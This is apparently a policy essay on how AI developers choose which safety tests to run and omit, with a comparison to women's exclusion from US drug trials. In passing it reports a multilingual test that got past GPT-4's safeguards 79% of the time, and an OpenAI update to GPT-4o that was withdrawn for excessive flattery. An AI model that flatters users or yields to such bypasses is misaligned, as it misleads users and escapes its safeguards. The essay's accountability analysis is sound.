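Test results probably matter more when a law relies on them. An obscure coding leaderboard probably matters less than critics suppose, since companies release models for commercial reasons and may treat a test as a formality. But in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues expect benchmarks to inform the EU AI Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems. These include systems that sort job applications, so a gap in a test could affect applicants who never chose to use AI.

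Developers also protect people from risks they never tested for, by fixing problems found after release. Gaikwad treats this as the strongest objection to the case for outside testers and accepts that such repairs help. In late 2023, another team got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time in a multilingual test, whereas the Llama model in Gaikwad's experiment gave unsafe answers to about 9% of non-English requests. The two tests used different models, so the drop is only a rough sign of progress. Repairs also depend on somebody reporting the problem, and incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so the people who could fix a harm to Yoruba speakers may never hear of it.

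In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it within days because it made the model too flattering. OpenAI said that its usual tests had generally looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release tracked flattery. OpenAI fixed the problem quickly because users could see the flattery in the model's replies. Users would take much longer to notice a change in their own lives, such as no longer seeing their friends.

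Omissions can also cost a company money through lawsuits and bad publicity, but that pressure works best for sudden, visible failures. When a harm is gradual and has many possible causes, the company keeps the revenue from longer conversations while users and their families bear most of the harm. Critics don't have to prove bad faith, just as a judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its case without anyone having to show that the shares would have changed the verdict. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside AI companies to narrow their work or approve a release early to meet a deadline.

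The people at risk have some say. Customers can switch products, voters choose the governments that run testing institutes, and campaigners took part in drafting the EU Code. Elections give a government's choice of topics a legitimacy that a company's list lacks, even when the government drops a topic, as Britain did with bias. But customers can't avoid a risk that no company has measured, and the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have been customers. The complaint that people at risk have no say therefore applies mainly to companies' own lists.

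Whoever holds the company to account will have an agenda too. Handing the whole list to a ministry or a campaign group would move the power to set the agenda without reducing it. This is a good objection to a complete transfer, but a much weaker one to a duty to publish reasons, because the company would still control its tests and critics could check the reasons it gave.

### Four defences of an omission

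Testing is expensive, so every organisation has to leave something out. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that even a basic outside audit of a leading developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a more thorough one $1 million or more. Suppose the company that sells the companion chatbot has $1 million for testing. If it spends $600,000 on tests for dangerous advice about suicide and $300,000 on tests for leaks of private conversations, it can't afford a $200,000 study of attachment.

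That is a defensible choice, and the company could show it was sincere by publishing a list of the tests it would run next if it had more money. If attachment is at the top of that list and the company spends its next $200,000 on a fourth coding benchmark, the budget was not the real reason. The company should also welcome help, because if it refuses a university's offer to do the study for free, its budget no longer explains the omission.

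Some checks cost almost nothing. Gaikwad's experiment in six languages took about two hours on an ordinary computer. A proper study would need native speakers to check the answers, but cost is not a good reason for any large developer to skip the rough version.

A company may instead say that nobody knows how to measure the risk. This defence has become weaker for attachment, because in October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard safety tests for future models. OpenAI wrote new sets of test questions, and a language model judges whether the chatbot's replies break the company's rules on unhealthy dependence. Other companies could do something similar. But this test examines replies and doesn't follow users, so a company could still honestly say that it can't tell before release whether people will see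 less of their friends after six months.

If a company's real reason for leaving a question out is that no method exists, it should be trying to find one, or at least describe a test it would accept. It should also hold the tests it likes to the same standard. A developer applies that standard selectively if it rejects an imperfect measure of attachment but advertises its score on an exam full of disputed answers.

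Fear of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold an answer but seldom a reason to leave out the question. Developers keep back details of how someone might use their models to make biological or nuclear weapons, and few people would want them to publish more. A sincere developer would still run the test, name the topic publicly and show the full results to someone who will keep them confidential. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving complete audit reports to the company's board, and sometimes to regulators, and a redacted version to the public. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has tested software with Anthropic and the UK's institute that lets both sides of an evaluation protect their secrets, though so far only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

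This defence can justify not asking a question at all when the test itself is dangerous, for example if the only convincing way to prove that a model can help create a pathogen would be to create the pathogen. It fails when publishing the answer would help only critics, as with a developer's score for racial bias, which would not help anyone build a bomb.

The last defence is that a bad test can be worse than none, because people relax when a model passes. Suppose 10 in every 100 models would cause a certain harm without precautions. A company that hasn't tested for the harm takes precautions that prevent it in half of those cases, so five models cause harm. The company then introduces a weak test that catches two of the 10. It withholds those two but drops its precautions for every model that passes, so eight models cause harm. If it had kept the precautions, only four would have. The danger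 comes from dropping the precautions, so a company that uses this defence should explain why it couldn't run the test and keep them.

The pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen through the skin, is a real example from medicine. Gaikwad recounts that manufacturers calibrated it mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that Black patients had dangerously low oxygen despite a normal reading nearly three times as often as white patients, and the normal reading gave doctors less reason to look further.

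But leaving a question out can also create false assurance. The flattering version of GPT-4o passed OpenAI's review partly because it did well on other tests, and Yu and colleagues warn that concentrating on familiar risks can lead to unwarranted confidence. A company that sincerely worries about misleading people will list the missing risk as "not tested" and publish how often its existing tests miss the problems they are meant to detect. If it raises the worry only about tests that might embarrass it, there is reason to suspect its motives.

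### What each remedy would change

The main proposals for making these choices accountable act at different stages, so adopting one doesn't remove the need for the others:

| Remedy | Stage it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Published statement of exclusions | Publishing the results | Which tests anyone runs |
| Legal duty to look beyond a list | Naming the topics | The developer's first judgment of what is serious |
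| Independent auditors who set the scope | Deciding which tests to run | Risks outside the auditors' own remit |
| Protected access for researchers | Deciding which tests to run | Who pays for the work |
| Funding assigned by another body | Funding the work | Access to unreleased models |
| Seats for affected groups | Naming the topics | The majority's power to refuse |

The easiest remedy is for test developers to state what their tests leave out. Gaikwad wants them to name the languages, jurisdictions and settings that each benchmark doesn't represent. Most of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed list no exclusions.

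Brundage and colleagues follow this practice in their proposal for audits. It covers harms that can be linked directly to a company's actions or failures to act, and they acknowledge that this leaves out slower changes in society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI for analysis. They checked their list against the 300 most recent entries in an incident database and found that it covered all the significant harms from leading general-purpose systems. This is only partly reassuring, because people don't file incident reports about a profession's gradual loss of skill. Publishing the exclusion lets readers raise this objection, but it doesn't ensure that anyone tests for the harms left out.

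A legal duty might make developers look harder for harms such as addiction to AI and emotional dependence. The EU Code makes its signatories consider risks beyond its four main ones, and Brundage and colleagues find that it partly covers these harms. They find that California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't cover them at all. The European Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, so it is too early to know whether developers are looking harder. A developer could meet a vague duty with one paragraph saying that it considered emotional dependence and found nothing serious.

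Independent auditors could challenge that paragraph if they controlled the scope of their own work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria and to change the scope when they find something unexpected. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would count the refusal against the company, as financial auditing standards allow.

Nobody was yet doing this in full at the end of 2025. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four assurance levels. At that level, auditors take most of the company's statements on trust. More limited outside testing has already led developers to fix some problems before release.

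If researchers without a contract attack a public chatbot to see how it fails, the company may close their accounts or sue them. A safe harbour would protect testing done in good faith. Brundage and colleagues would offer it only to people who follow established best practices, so that careless testers remain liable for damage. The protection would help outsiders ask questions that the developer would never have chosen, but it wouldn't give them inside access to the company. Most outside evaluators still have only an ordinary user's access.

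Auditors who depend on a few large clients may also avoid awkward questions. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as a warning. At the top two of their four levels, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay, but they consider the third level very difficult to reach today. The proposed common fund could supply the money, and a separate body could assign the testers so that no company can pick a lenient one. That body would then have agenda power over the testers, much as the British government has over its institute.

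Giving affected groups seats on a committee may achieve less than expected. If two former users joined the chatbot company's committee and supported the attachment test, the committee would still reject it, by five to four instead of five to two. They would achieve more with a right to order one test a year. American rules require the boards that review medical research to include at least one member from outside the institution and one whose main concerns are not scientific. But those boards judge studies proposed by others rather than setting the research agenda. It is also hard to say who should represent the victims of a possible pandemic, since anyone could become one.

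Several bodies should probably be able to add questions, but none should be able to remove another's. The developer would keep its own list, and auditors, regulators and affected groups could each add to it within a fixed budget. Wrongly removing a question can hide a risk for years, which is worse than wasting some money on an unnecessary one. The exception is questions that are too dangerous to ask, which somebody must be able to refuse, though they should have to record why.

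### Women in drug trials after 1993

American drug regulation shows how long it can take to reverse an exclusion. In 1977, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that companies keep women who could become pregnant out of most early trials. The danger was real, as thalidomide had caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide. The recommendation had no legal force and made an exception for life-threatening diseases, but companies generally followed it. According to the FDA's later account, advocates for women argued that it also discouraged companies from admitting women to later trials.

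In 1992, GAO's *Women's Health*, an audit for Congress, urged the FDA to tell companies more explicitly how to include women in drug trials. The FDA published a new guideline in July 1993. It encouraged women to join early trials and asked companies to check whether a drug affected men and women differently (FDA, *Evaluation of Sex Differences in Clinical Investigations*, 2025). The FDA also wanted review boards, investigators and patients to have more say in deciding whether women took part (FDA, 1993). Applied Clinical Trials notes that a separate law, signed six weeks earlier, covered studies funded by the National Institutes of Health.

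The new guideline wasn't binding either. A few years later an FDA deputy commissioner, Mary Pendergast, complained in *FDA to mandate women in clinical trials* that a quarter of trials still automatically excluded women. The agency then added rules with legal force. From 1998, companies had to present their existing results separately for men and women, and from 2000 the FDA could halt some trials that excluded people because they could have children.

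GAO's *Women's Health* (2001) checked 36 applications for new drugs. Women made up 52% of all participants but only 22% of those in the small early trials that set the dose. The 1977 policy had closed those trials, among others, to many women. About a third of the applications broke the 1998 rule. The FDA hadn't noticed because it had no system for checking, and it had never used its power to halt a trial. The guideline can't explain all of the 52%, since the FDA had said in 1993 that companies already generally included both sexes.

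More recent results are mixed. *Sex representation in trials relative to indication-specific disease burden in FDA-approved drugs* (Zaaijer and Groen, 2026) examined 191 groups of participants in late-stage trials of drugs approved between 2015 and 2023. In 67% of the groups, women's share of participants matched or exceeded their share of people with the disease. Women were underrepresented in 8 of 11 trials for cardiovascular disease and 13 of 19 for autoimmune and inflammatory disease. The researchers found no trend over the nine years, but they had too few data points to rule one out. Their figures don't cover early trials, where the GAO had found the largest gap.

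Including women doesn't guarantee that anyone will look for a difference or agree about what it means. In 2013, after the sleeping pill zolpidem had been on sale for nearly 20 years, the FDA halved the recommended dose for women. According to the agency's *Questions and Answers*, women clear the drug more slowly, and new data had shown that enough could remain the next morning to impair their driving. *Zolpidem and Gender* (2019) confirmed that women cleared it more slowly but found no evidence of impaired driving eight hours after a standard dose, and concluded that the evidence didn't support the lower dose.

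A regulator can also narrow its own questions. FDA's draft *Study of Sex Differences in the Clinical Evaluation of Medical Products* (2025), meant to replace the 1993 guideline, still recommends enrolling more women. But Eglovitch's *FDA revises guidance on studying sex differences, removing gender references* (2026) reports that the agency deleted an earlier draft's references to gender and intersex traits, in line with a Trump administration order. Other gaps remain. According to *EMA Publishes Comments on ICH E21*, the final international guideline on including pregnant and breastfeeding people isn't expected until early 2028.

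The comparison with AI fails in some important ways. The FDA can keep a drug off the market, so companies have good reason to follow even its recommendations. The European Commission's power over AI models is the nearest equivalent, and that power is new. The FDA also knew whom it had left out. Researchers can compare women's share of a trial with their share of patients, but there is no such figure for how many questions about attachment a safety test should contain. Most gaps in AI tests also didn't begin with an official recommendation that one agency could withdraw.

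AI also changes much faster than drugs do. Zolpidem was the same drug in 2013 as when it first went on sale, so even a very late correction could help the people taking it. The GAO was still finding widespread breaches eight years after the 1993 guideline. If a new question took that long to become routine in AI safety testing, developers would probably have replaced every model now in use by then.
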